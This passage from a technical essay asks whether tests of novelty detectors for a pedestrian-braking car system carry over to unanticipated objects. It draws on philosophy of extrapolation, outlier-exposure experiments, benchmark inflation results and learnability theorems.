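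Philosophers of science have discussed the same problem for experiments, such as testing a substance on animals to learn whether it is toxic to humans. According to Reiss (2017), a difference between two systems is important if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation, as the digestive system would be for toxicity. Researchers have to know something about humans to tell whether the result carries over, and Daniel Steel has pointed out that they may need to know so much that the experiment becomes superfluous. He calls this the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) argues that recent strategies in econometrics fall into it because they need so much information about the target population that researchers could identify the effect from that population alone.

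The detector's engineers face the same circle, because the road sample they would need to compare scores would already give them R_U. Khosrowi generalises the circle to an "extrapolator's bind" in *What's successful extrapolation*. He asks that the original evidence stay relevant and not be displaced by the supplementary knowledge. By that standard, the 1,000 outliers must contribute something the road data does not already show.

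*External Validity* (2022) disagrees with Steel. It argues that philosophers already have a satisfactory account of when predictive inferences of this kind are good, and that some of them are deductive. It concludes that the demand to break the circle is misplaced for predictions. The earlier correction for debris is deductive. If recall on each kind of outlier is the same on the road as in the test, and the engineers know the proportions, overall recall follows by arithmetic. This is a good defence of extrapolation across known kinds, but for an unanticipated kind the engineers have no recall figure to use in the calculation.

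They would need a general fact about the detector. If SMIRK's autoencoder copied everything unfamiliar poorly, its recall would carry over to unanticipated objects, and nobody would have to list them. But an unfamiliar object with a plain, smooth surface may be easy to copy. The missed doughnuts in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests suggest that other methods also miss some objects close to the training classes. Theorems about unseen outliers show what one has to assume to exclude such cases.

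### Circular arguments and weak inductions

Nothing the engineers have done so far is circular in the strict sense. An argument is circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, or if the only reason to accept a premise is that one already accepts the conclusion.

Developers could easily write such an argument into a safety case. In its 2019 specification, ISO asks them to explain why the distribution of test inputs represents the general operational environment or the specific use case. They might assume that their surrogates are representative, infer from the 97% that the detector will handle novelty on the road, and then cite that expected success as a sign that the surrogates covered the right things. They would then be assuming the representativeness they set out to show.

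Another circle arises when the detector itself counts the novelty. Imagine a fleet whose cars save a picture whenever the detector raises an alarm. After a year, engineers have confirmed 90 novel objects in these pictures. They find that the detector flagged every novel object in the log, and they also report 90 as the number of novel objects the fleet met. The first finding was certain in advance, since an object that the detector missed never entered the log. If the fleet met N novel objects and the detector's recall is r, the log holds about

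r × N

of them. It contains 90 whether there were 100 objects and recall was 90%, or 900 objects and recall was 10%. A worse detector would even make the roads look less surprising.

The engineers can avoid this circularity by counting novel objects without relying on the detector. People could review a random sample of the unflagged frames, but this takes a great deal of work when novelty is rare. Using a second detector may take less work. If it finds 80 novel objects, and the first detector also flagged 60 of them, the first detector's recall is about 60/80, or 75%, and the total number of novel objects is about 120. This calculation assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent. If both were trained on the same pictures, they will probably miss many of the same objects, and the 75% estimate will be too high.

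Computed measures of surprise carry a related risk. *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF’s Unknown Unsafe Scenarios* (Singh, van Hassel and colleagues, 2024) uses an optimisation algorithm to search for dangerous, unknown and probable scenarios at an intersection. It identifies the unknown ones with a proprietary measure called "unexpectedness" and takes the probabilities from distributions of road-user behaviour. The search itself is not circular, but using the same measure to argue that few unknown scenarios remain would be, because the count would omit any scenario that the measure does not rate as unexpected.

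Inferring from varied outliers to new ones is a different kind of argument, and premise 4 is weakest against it. Suppose the engineers freeze a detector, test it on 20 types of outlier it never saw, and find a recall above 90% on each. They then encounter a 21st type. If the order of the 21 types is random, a single failing type is equally likely to come at any position, so the probability that the first 20 pass and the 21st fails is at most 1 in 21. This inference is not circular, because the detector could have failed on any of the 20 types. The test itself provides some evidence that its results carry over to new types. Experiments that train detectors on some outliers and test them on others use the same reasoning.

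The weak point is the random order. The unanticipated type comes last because nobody thought of it, and whatever made people overlook it may also affect the detector, though it isn't obvious in which direction. People may overlook an object because it looks ordinary, and the detector may then miss it too. But they may also fail to imagine something because it is bizarre, and bizarre objects are probably the easiest to flag. For instance, the best method in Krumpl and colleagues' tests did far better on unrelated pictures than on other foods.

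Recall differs so much between known kinds of outlier that an average over them is a poor prediction for any single new kind. It is a better prediction of average recall over many new kinds, provided that they have a similar mix of easy and hard cases. It is therefore fairer to call the usual inference from a recall figure weak than to call it circular.

### Unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford makes the best-known argument about things nobody has thought of, in this case scientific theories. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) summarises it as follows. Scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of reasonable alternatives to well-established theories, as became clear when later scientists accepted theories that none of their predecessors had considered. Scientists also typically work by elimination, rejecting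 the rivals they know of and keeping the theory that remains. If the past is a guide, today's scientists have probably not considered all the serious alternatives either, so elimination is unreliable.

Hazard analysis has a similar structure. Engineers list the ways a car could become dangerous, deal with each, and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how complete the list is, and every accident with an unlisted cause is evidence that such lists tend to be incomplete. Like Stanford's argument, this one relies on a record of actual failures, which makes it more serious than the philosophical point that anything might happen.

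Stanford's critics have asked which alternatives should count. A neglected theory was a serious omission only if it was reasonably probable at the time, and it is unclear whether to judge that probability by the views of scientists then, the views of scientists now, or some objective standard. Critics also complain that he does not specify which domains his argument covers. Both objections have parallels in driving. Almost every hazard list omits a falling piano, and few people would call that a failure of analysis. A record of surprises in city traffic may also be a poor guide to surprises on a fenced motorway.

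The comparison with theories also has limits, because a car that meets an unlisted object may record a picture of it. Engineers can collect these pictures and count how often such encounters happen. This is much harder to do for theories that nobody has yet thought of, since rival theories can fit the same evidence for a century.

Stanford's argument is itself an induction from the alternatives that scientists once overlooked to those they are overlooking now. A sceptic who cites past surprises to show that hazard lists are incomplete is reasoning in the same way, and so cannot consistently hold that evidence about unanticipated types is impossible. The sceptic has better data than the engineers with their 1,000 outliers, because the past surprises were unanticipated. The engineers could use the same data by testing the detector on objects that surprised earlier developers.

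### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayesian statisticians have a name for the possibility that nothing on the list is true. If H₁ to Hₙ are all the hypotheses that anyone has proposed, the catch-all hypothesis C is that every one of them is false. The probability of some evidence E is then

P(E) = P(E|H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E|Hₙ)P(Hₙ) + P(E|C)P(C)

The problem is the factor P(E|C), the likelihood of the catch-all. A specific hypothesis usually makes some outcomes more probable than others, but it is unclear how probable a given measurement is if the true theory is one that nobody has formulated. Barnard put a related objection to his fellow statistician Savage in an exchange published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only if all possibilities are taken into account, and Barnard did not believe that anyone can enumerate all the hypotheses that might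 explain a set of data.

The earlier formula that splits R_U into a part with recall R_S and a remainder with recall R_V has the same form if V now stands for everything unlisted. Tests on surrogates don't measure R_V, and substituting R_S for it assumes that unlisted types are like listed ones.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, propose a more careful treatment called open-minded Bayesianism. They keep the catch-all but give it a set of probability assignments, so nobody has to invent a single figure. When someone proposes a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios among the old hypotheses. For example, if two hypotheses have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the catch-all has 10%. The new theory might take 4 of those 10 points, and the first two hypotheses would stay at two to one. Their original method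 does not preserve the classical Bayesian guarantee of eventually merging with the true hypothesis, but a modified, forward-looking version preserves a form of it.

Similarly, moving a newly discovered scenario from Area 3 to Area 2 makes the unlisted part smaller but does not show how much is left. For R_V, the open-minded approach would keep the full range from 0% to 100%, as in the earlier calculation, until there is evidence to narrow it.

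Such evidence is easier to get for a detector than for a scientific theory. P(E|C) depends on theories that nobody can write down, whereas R_V is the share of actual encounters with unlisted things in which the detector raises an alarm. Engineers can estimate R_V by recording such encounters independently of the detector and then running the frozen detector on the pictures. The estimate applies to the roads and period that the record covers.

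## Training on chosen outliers and testing on others

Recording enough novel encounters on the road takes a long time, but engineers can meanwhile run a similar experiment with the outliers they already have. They develop the detector with some outlier datasets and test it on another that they did not use at all for training or tuning. This held-out-dataset test measures how well detection carries over from one kind of known unknown to another. Its results are relevant to premise 4 of the circularity argument, that a test cannot itself justify generalizing from the tested outliers to others.

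The experiment matters most when developers have trained a detector on outliers, because the detector may have learned to recognise those outliers and little else.

### How outlier exposure works

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) starts from a classifier that gives every image a probability for each of k classes. The simplest detector flags an image as abnormal when the largest of these probabilities is low. It fails whenever the network confidently assigns an unfamiliar object to a familiar class, as neural networks tend to do.

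Outlier exposure trains the network out of this habit. During training, the network receives ordinary images with their labels and also surrogate outliers, which need no labels. The training minimises

loss = E[−log f_y(x)] + λ × E[H(U, f(x′))]

The first term is the usual classification loss. It averages over ordinary images x and is small when the network gives a high probability f_y(x) to the correct class y. The second term averages over surrogate outliers x′. It contains the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the network's prediction,

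H(U, f(x′)) = −(1/k) Σ log f_c(x′), summed over the k classes c

which is smallest when every class gets the same probability. The factor λ sets how much the second term counts.

Suppose a network with ten classes gives a picture of a house number a 91% probability of being a dog and 1% for each of the other nine classes. The cross-entropy is then 4.15. If the network gave each class 10%, the cross-entropy would be 2.30, its lowest possible value. With λ at 0.5, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for images, the picture adds 2.08 to the loss in the first case and 1.15 in the second. Training therefore evens out the predictions for such pictures, lowering the largest probability from 91% towards 10%.

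The formula does not include the outliers that the system will meet later. The developer has to hope that training that lowers the network's confidence on the surrogates will also lower its confidence on those later outliers.

### The claim of transfer

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues took their surrogate outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. They tested on eight other outlier sets, including textures, house numbers, scenes and random noise. Training on the surrogates raised average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%. With the detector set to catch 95% of the outliers, false alarms on ordinary images fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, AUROC rose from 64.9% to 92.2%.

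They concluded that the network learns heuristics that generalise to unseen kinds of outlier. Their best evidence comes from a network trained on house numbers and exposed to natural photographs as outliers. Exposure cut its false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters. Emojis look nothing like natural photographs, so the training outliers do not always have to resemble the test outliers. But house numbers are a narrow class of images, and the unexposed network already had an AUROC of about 98%.

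The gains were much smaller for some outliers close to the training classes. For a network trained on 365 types of scene and tested on 69 others, AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1% after exposure. With CIFAR-100 for training and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. When the two datasets were swapped, it rose from 87.9% to 93.3%, so closeness doesn't fully explain the small gains. Still, an unfamiliar type of vehicle or a person in a mascot costume probably resembles the 69 scene types more than it resembles emojis.

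Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the choice of surrogates matters. Training on ordinary images with added noise did not help the network detect other outliers. More varied surrogates improved detection up to a point. When a CIFAR-10 network was exposed to 10 classes from CIFAR-100, another summary score, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes, but only to 85.3% with 50. Cutting the web collection to 50,000 images also caused hardly any loss. This is encouraging for engineers, who can collect 30 kinds of outlier more easily than 80 million pictures. However, giving the hardest surrogates more weight improved detection of the hardest outliers and made detection of noise slightly worse, so training for one kind of novelty may slightly weaken detection of another.

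### Larger benchmarks

Six years later, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) suggested that the advantage was less general. The paper first confirmed the old result on small images. With CIFAR-10 for training and 300,000 random images as surrogates, exposure raised average AUROC on six outlier sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. The paper then tested larger photographs and a larger network with two surrogate sets, one of scenes and the other, YFCC15M, of general photographs. On average over these tests, both exposed networks did worse than a network with ordinary training.

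For example, they trained networks on some bird species and used other species as test outliers. On the easier of two groups of unfamiliar species, AUROC was 88.3% with ordinary training, 79.2% after exposure to scenes and 75.2% after exposure to YFCC15M. Exposure to scenes helped slightly on one set of new ImageNet classes, though, raising AUROC from 80.3% to 82.4%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the surrogates are to the test outliers. They measured this in the network's feature space, where each image is represented by a list of numbers the network computes from it. For every test outlier, they found the K nearest surrogates and averaged the distances. The exposed network was worse at detecting outlier sets with larger average distances. The nearest neighbours of a test outlier were mostly surrogates on the small benchmarks, but often were not on the large ones.

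This correlation is not conclusive, because the network, the surrogates and the type of outlier all changed between the small and large benchmarks. Some of the large tests used corrupted or artistic images of familiar classes, which surrogates showing new objects may not help to detect. But Wang and colleagues also tried YFCC15M on the small benchmark, where this far larger collection did no better than the 300,000 random images. The choice of surrogates therefore seems to matter more than their number, as Hendrycks and colleagues had also found.

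The two papers disagree about whether closeness is necessary. The emoji result shows that it isn't always. A likely explanation is that a network trained only on digits can treat almost anything without digits as abnormal, while a network that has to accept 1,000 varied classes has no such simple rule. Perception software for cars probably lies between the two, because it has few classes but they appear against all kinds of backgrounds.

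### Training, tuning and testing on outliers

The choice of surrogates affects a result most obviously through training, because training changes the detector's weights. Developers can reduce this problem by testing on a different collection, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, but the two collections can still have much in common. Their surrogates for Tiny ImageNet came from a 22,000-class version of ImageNet, and one of their test sets consisted of other ImageNet classes, although they had removed all shared images. Training on the surrogates raised AUROC on that test set from 72.8% to 97.9%, but it raised AUROC just as much on a set of textures from elsewhere, so the common source probably explains little of the gain.

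Tuning changes much less, often a single number, but it can still go wrong. Suppose ordinary images score between 1 and 3 and the surrogates between 10 and 12. Every threshold between 3 and 10 separates them perfectly, and a developer might reasonably choose the midpoint, 6.5. An unfamiliar object that scores 5 would then pass as ordinary. A threshold set only from ordinary images, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, would lie just below 3 and flag the object. SMIRK's developers took this kind of risk when they used outliers to help set their threshold.

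Developers also tune other settings on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using specially made validation outliers, which they kept separate from the test sets. These included images cut into 16 patches and shuffled, and blends of two photographs. Some earlier methods were tuned separately for each test set, which is impossible for an object that has not yet appeared.

Surrogate outliers can influence the result even when a developer uses them only for testing, because the developer may test several detectors and keep the best. If 20 detectors all have a true recall of 90%, a test with 200 outliers measures each one's recall with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If their random errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 94% on average. More outliers would shrink this statistical effect, but the developer would still have picked the detector that suits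 the surrogates best, and a different one might do better on the road.

### OD-test

In their 2018 paper *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little tried to measure how much a test overstates a detector's ability when the same outlier dataset is used for both tuning and testing. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets. The developer trains on a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10, then uses a second dataset to fit the rest of the detector, which may be a single threshold or an entire classifier. The test measures how accurately the detector separates new source images from images in a third dataset. Shafaei and his co-authors repeated this for every suitable combination of datasets and averaged the results.

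They compared 308 such triplets with 46 ordinary pairs, which used the same outlier dataset for fitting and testing. The most striking result came from a neural network trained directly to tell the source from the second dataset. It was almost perfect on pairs, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset, where guessing gives 50%.

The tests contained equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers. If the network still accepted nearly all the ordinary images, as its results on pairs suggest, its 68% accuracy means it caught only about 36% of the outliers.

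Methods that had less to fit to the training outliers lost less accuracy when tested on others. ODIN, which slightly alters each image and then applies a threshold to the network's confidence, did best. But no method averaged 80% accuracy, and most did worse on larger and more varied images. Autoencoders like SMIRK's, for example, were nearly perfect on handwritten digits but deteriorated quickly on more complex pictures.

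OD-test also produced a practical lesson about autoencoders. The copying error of an outlier can be unusually small as well as unusually large, so Shafaei and his co-authors flagged an image when

(e − μ)² > τ

where e is the error, μ a typical value and τ the threshold. This improved accuracy. SMIRK flags only large errors, so it would miss a smooth, easily copied object that this rule could catch.

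These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks date from 2018, most of the images were tiny, and detectors have improved a great deal since. But the methods with the most freedom to fit lost the most, which raised the question of what they had been fitting.

### Inflation

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, answer this question with a much more controlled experiment. They took 11 published ImageNet networks and trained networks with six architectures on CIFAR-100. They left the networks unchanged and fitted detectors on top of them, using five outlier datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100.

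Suppose one of the five outlier datasets is Textures. Lee and Kang split each outlier dataset and the ordinary images in half. In the within-dataset protocol, they fit the detector on the first halves of the ordinary images and Textures, and test it on the second halves. In the held-out protocol, they replace the first half of Textures with the first halves of the other four outlier datasets, and keep the same test images. Neither protocol tests the detector on images used to fit it, but the within-dataset protocol fits it on other images from Textures.

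Write w(t) for the AUROC on dataset t in the within-dataset protocol and h(t) for the AUROC in the held-out protocol. The inflation is the average difference over the set T of outlier datasets:

I = (1/|T|) Σ (w(t) − h(t)), summed over all t in T

To judge how much fitting helps, they also needed a good detector that uses no outliers. Their detector, VarRatio, measures the distance from an image's features to the average features of each class. The image counts as abnormal if even the nearest class is far away, or if all the classes are about equally far. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the networks.

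| Detector | ImageNet, within-dataset | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within-dataset | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, tuned on the test dataset's other half | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on the same 13 measures | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
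| Linear fit on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

In the usual kind of test, the linear fit on all features gains almost 10 points on ImageNet over the detector without fitting, but only about 2.5 of these remain on a held-out dataset. On CIFAR-100 it gains almost 14 points in the usual test but loses 6 on held-out data, so developers who relied on the usual test would install a detector that is worse than the one without fitting, which requires no outliers.

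At a 5% false-alarm rate, the linear fit on ImageNet catches 95% of the outliers in the within-dataset protocol and 65% in the held-out one, while VarRatio catches 58%. On CIFAR-100, the linear fit catches 74% and 20% respectively, and VarRatio catches 27%.

The 95% is a fair estimate of R_S, the recall on the surrogate population, but a random split of the surrogates can't estimate anything else. The same would be true of the braking engineers' 97% if they had trained on half of their collection and tested on the other half.

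### Dataset identity

Lee and Kang call the cause "dataset identity." A detector can separate ordinary images from a collection of textures by learning what is typical of textures, for instance that the network represents them as somewhat similar to honeycombs and chain mail. This works well on textures the detector wasn't trained on, but it doesn't help with house numbers, which the network may represent differently.

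Ordinary overfitting would be a simpler explanation. A model with many parameters can memorise its training examples, and the linear fit on all features has many more parameters than the fit on 13 measures. To test this, Lee and Kang kept the 13 measures on ImageNet and replaced the linear fit with larger and larger neural networks. The number of parameters rose from 13 to about 540,000, but the inflation rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points. Held-out AUROC hardly changed, from 90.2% for the smallest fit to 89.8% for the largest.

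It mattered far more whether the input revealed which classes an image resembles. Suppose a network has three classes, dog, lorry and cup. One outlier lies at distances 2, 9 and 8 from them, and another at distances 9, 2 and 8. A detector trained on the first can learn that outliers lie near dogs, and will then be wrong about the second. If the distances are sorted from smallest to largest, both lists become 2, 8, 9. The detector can still learn that outliers lie at certain distances from the classes, but not which distance belongs to which class.

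Lee and Kang made this comparison with the full lists of distances, so both versions contained the same numbers and used the same fitting method. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points for the unsorted lists and 3.1 points for the sorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 points for the unsorted lists and 6.8 points for the sorted ones. The inflation was larger for the unsorted lists on all 17 networks and architectures.

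Developers should not necessarily hide the classes, however. On ImageNet, the unsorted lists had a slightly higher average AUROC even on held-out datasets, 90.1% against 88.9%. On CIFAR-100 they did worse, 76.1% against 80.0%. Knowing which classes an outlier resembles can evidently improve detection, but it makes the usual test a much less reliable measure of the improvement.

### The geometry of the loss

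For linear fits there is a formula for the loss. Let Δ_t be the arrow that leads from the average ordinary image to the average image of outlier dataset t in feature space. A linear detector measures how far an image lies along a single direction. In the within-dataset protocol, the best direction is Δ_t itself, and the two groups are separated by its full length, ‖Δ_t‖. In the held-out protocol, the fit only knows the average arrow of the other datasets. If this makes an angle θ_t with Δ_t, the separation shrinks to ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t. The loss is therefore

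‖Δ_t‖ × (1 − cos θ_t)

Lengths here are in standard deviations, adjusted for how the features vary together. The formula assumes that the features vary together in the same way for ordinary images and outliers.

If all outlier datasets lay in the same direction from the ordinary images, the cosine would be 1 and no separation would be lost. The cosine averaged 0.91 on ImageNet for inputs that hide the classes, so about 9% of the separation is lost, but only 0.42 for inputs that reveal them, so more than half is lost. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

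The formula also limits what the result can predict, because developers can calculate the angle between Textures and another dataset only if they have pictures from both. They have no pictures of an object that nobody has anticipated, so they cannot calculate Δ_t for it. The average cosine of 0.42 describes only the five datasets in the benchmark.

### One tuned constant

Fitting a detector to chosen outliers did not always inflate the results. Many published detectors contain a single constant, which researchers commonly choose on one outlier dataset that a benchmark designates for validation. Lee and Kang tested this practice with a detector that subtracts α times the variance of the class distances from the smallest distance, where α is the constant. Tuning α on half of the test dataset inflated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Tuning it on the designated dataset produced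 no measurable inflation on average on either benchmark.

One reason is that a single constant can hold little information about a dataset. For example, it cannot encode that outliers lie near dogs, because neither the smallest distance nor the variance identifies the class. The zero also follows partly from the design of the comparison. Lee and Kang point out that the designated dataset is one of the five test sets for ImageNet and one of the six for CIFAR-100. The reported figures for the other test sets are already held-out results. The comparison therefore mainly shows that one dataset was as good as several for choosing α.

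The tuned detector also had little advantage over VarRatio to lose. It scored 89.4% on ImageNet, 0.3 points more than VarRatio, and 80.7% on CIFAR-100, 0.1 points less. Lee and Kang conclude that choosing one constant in this way is sound, which seems right for a constant like α. But their experiment doesn't show that it is sound for thresholds like SMIRK's, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so measuring inflation in AUROC can't reveal a badly placed one.

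### How much carries over

The experiments count against a strict reading of premise 4, on which a test provides no evidence at all about other outliers. If that were true, detectors fitted on some datasets should do no better than chance on others, or at least no better than detectors without fitting. But on ImageNet the linear fit kept a gain of 2.5 points on datasets it had not used, and outlier exposure helped on many different test sets in 2018. VarRatio uses no outliers, so every outlier dataset is held out for it, and it still reached 89% on ImageNet and 81% on CIFAR-100.

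More varied surrogates also improved transfer. With the unsorted distances on ImageNet, held-out AUROC was 84.8% when Lee and Kang fitted on one outlier dataset and 90.1% when they fitted on four. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 67.0% with one to 76.1% with five. Both were still rising at the largest number of datasets tested. Outlier datasets therefore have something in common that a detector can learn. Lee and Kang may well have underestimated how much, because five datasets are few compared with the millions of web pictures available to Hendrycks and colleagues. Lee and Kang also did not try outlier exposure, which changes the network itself. The decline that Wang and colleagues found on larger benchmarks suggests that outlier exposure has a similar problem, but nobody has yet measured the two effects in the same experiment.

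Contaminated test sets are unlikely to explain the inflation, because both protocols use the same test images, so most of the error should cancel out.

The more serious limitation is that people chose the held-out datasets too. All of Lee and Kang's outlier sets are public, and most have been in use for years, so holding one out does not make it an unknown unknown. Even VarRatio's designers knew these benchmarks. They checked how much they could have gained by tuning its formula to the test sets, and the gain was typically only 0.2 points, which is reassuring about this score.

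Held-out classes are also chosen in advance. One benchmark in *OpenOOD* (2022), a suite of out-of-distribution detection tests, averages results over five splits of CIFAR-10 into six training classes and four outlier classes, but the outliers always come from the same ten predefined classes.

Held-out tests are therefore evidence about how well a detector transfers from some known unknowns to others. Extending that evidence to unknown unknowns takes the same induction as going from 20 types of outlier to a 21st, with only five or six datasets to support it. Both inductions are weak because an object that nobody anticipated is not a random draw from the same population as the tested outliers.

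The braking engineers can still learn a good deal by fitting the detector four times, each time leaving out one of their four kinds of outlier and testing on that kind. Suppose recall is 90% for animals, 55% for debris, 95% for shapes and 96% for the other pictures. The average is 84%, well below the original 97%, and the result for debris shows that the detector had relied on examples of debris to recognise it. For a fifth kind of object, of which the engineers have no examples, 55% would be a more cautious guess than 97%, but the test doesn't rule out a much lower figure.

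## What can be proved about detecting unseen outliers

A proof might give a lower limit on recall for unseen outliers, which tests on known outliers cannot. Learning theorists have worked out which assumptions such a proof would need. They start from the fact that a detector's recall is zero on any population of outliers that lies entirely within the set of inputs it accepts, however well it does on other populations.

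For SMIRK, A contains every image that the autoencoder copies well enough, perhaps including one of a plain plastic sheet lying across the lane.

### A no-free-lunch theorem

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a new detection method, proves that for every detector and every population of ordinary inputs, there is a population of outliers on which the detector does no better than random guessing. Results like this, which show that no method works well on every possible problem, are commonly called "no free lunch" theorems.

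The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of ordinary inputs and outliers. The share of wrong decisions is then

error = ½ × (false-alarm rate + 1 − recall)

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a recall of 97%, the error is 4%. The error is at least 50%, no better than guessing, whenever recall is no higher than the false-alarm rate. The theorem fixes the detector and the ordinary inputs but leaves the choice of outliers open, so we can choose a population of outliers that the detector flags no more often than it flags ordinary inputs.

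This proof does not require the outliers to differ from the ordinary inputs. If the two populations are identical, any detector's recall equals its false-alarm rate and its error is exactly 50%, but an engineer would not care about "outliers" that are ordinary road images. The outliers could also be only those ordinary images that the detector accepts. That population differs from the ordinary one and gives a recall of zero, but missing these images is just as harmless.

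For this result to matter for safety, the outliers must be inputs that never occur among the ordinary ones. Such outliers exist whenever A, the set of inputs the detector accepts, contains anything beyond the ordinary inputs. A detector avoids this problem only if it accepts nothing else, and to build one, developers would have to know exactly which inputs are ordinary.

Seleznova and colleagues therefore redefine the task as finding that boundary, and they prove a guarantee that needs no assumption about the outliers. Suppose a network describes each image by two features, and in every ordinary image the second is exactly twice the first. If the features change continuously with the image, an image with features 1 and 3 cannot be ordinary. An image with features 4 and 8 fits the pattern but may still show something new. The guarantee can thus certify that a flag is correct, but it gives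 no lower limit on recall. If the ordinary images vary in every direction that the features allow, it certifies no flags.

### Domains, risk and learnability

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a learning algorithm can find a good detector from ordinary data alone. A domain in their framework is one population of ordinary inputs mixed with one population of outliers. A domain space is the set of all domains in which the algorithm has to succeed. If π is the share of outliers in the mixture, and we ignore confusions among the known classes, the risk of a detector is

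risk = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × (1 − recall)

Detection is learnable in a domain space if some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every domain in the space.

The domain space has a similar role to the engineers' list of outliers. Engineers have to collect a surrogate set item by item, but a theorist can define a domain space by a property, for example that every outlier differs from all ordinary inputs by some minimum amount. A theorem about that space also covers objects nobody has thought of, as long as they have the property. A domain space defined this way is therefore a candidate for the linking assumption that, by the circularity argument, a test cannot supply.

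Fang and colleagues found a condition that every learnable case must meet. The lowest achievable risk must equal the weighted sum of the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate, with each rate minimized separately. That sum is zero if the available detectors include one that accepts everything, and so raises no false alarms, and one that flags everything, and so misses nothing. The condition then requires a detector that makes practically no errors of either kind.

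When ordinary inputs and outliers overlap, detection is not learnable in the space of all domains, except in trivial cases where the algorithm has no real choice of detector. Suppose an image of a plain grey surface makes up 10% of ordinary inputs and 20% of outliers, and nothing in the image reveals which it is. If half of all inputs are outliers, flagging the grey images adds 5 percentage points to the risk and accepting them adds 10. If only a tenth are outliers, flagging adds 9 points and accepting adds 2. The better choice depends on π, the share of inputs that are outliers, and training data without outliers contain no information about π.

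Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem for detectors of limited complexity, a class that normally includes neural networks of a given size. They obtain similar results for AUROC, so evaluating detectors without a threshold does not avoid the problem.

They find an exception when the number of possible inputs is finite, provided the network is large enough. Digital images technically qualify, but even at 32 by 32 pixels there are about 10^7398 possible colour images. With enough data, a learner could memorise every ordinary image and flag all others, but nobody will ever have that much data.

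Car developers know roughly which roads their system is for, so they don't have to handle every possible population of ordinary inputs. Fang and colleagues also consider this easier case, with a finite number of ordinary populations and a bounded input space. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ordinary population, a single detector can come close to the best result on all the outlier populations paired with it. Whether a pedestrian-braking system meets this condition depends on which outliers belong in the domain space, and whoever applies the theorem has to decide that.

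### How much training data is enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) get more positive results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by relaxing the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. In uniform learning, a fixed number of training samples, known in advance, is enough for every domain in the space. In non-uniform learning, the number can depend on the domain, but the algorithm always stops eventually.

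A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. It has 1,000 types of object: 999 are ordinary and equally common, and one is the outlier. After 499 training samples, the learner has seen at most 499 types. It can catch the outlier by flagging every unseen type, but then it also flags at least half of all ordinary objects, and if it accepts every unseen type instead, it misses the outlier. After 10,000 samples, it has seen practically all the ordinary types and can flag anything else. But if there were a million types, 10,000 samples would cover at most 1% of them. No fixed number of samples is enough for every case, so uniform learning is impossible. A learner can still succeed by flagging every unseen type and collecting data until it flags few new ordinary objects.

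This strategy relies on ordinary objects recurring exactly. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a detector that accepts only images it has already seen would flag nearly every image. It therefore has to accept some unseen images. Some assumption has to determine which ones, and Garov and Chaudhuri compare several such assumptions.

| Assumption about ordinary and novel inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
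|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not possible in general | Not possible in general |
| They are further apart than a known distance τ | Possible | Possible if the ordinary inputs fit within a known diameter |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two populations has a density with a known limit on how sharply it changes | Possible | Possible if the ordinary inputs fit within a known diameter |
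| They do not overlap, and the ordinary inputs form a convex region | Not possible in general in two or more dimensions | Not possible in general in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the ordinary inputs also have a density | Possible | Not possible in general, even with a known diameter |

In the first row, which is the most discouraging, Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning rule can keep its expected risk below π(1 − π) in every domain without overlap. If 10% of inputs are outliers, this bound is 9%, barely better than the 10% risk of a detector that accepts everything. However many samples the learner has, different domains fit them equally well but have outliers in different gaps between the samples.

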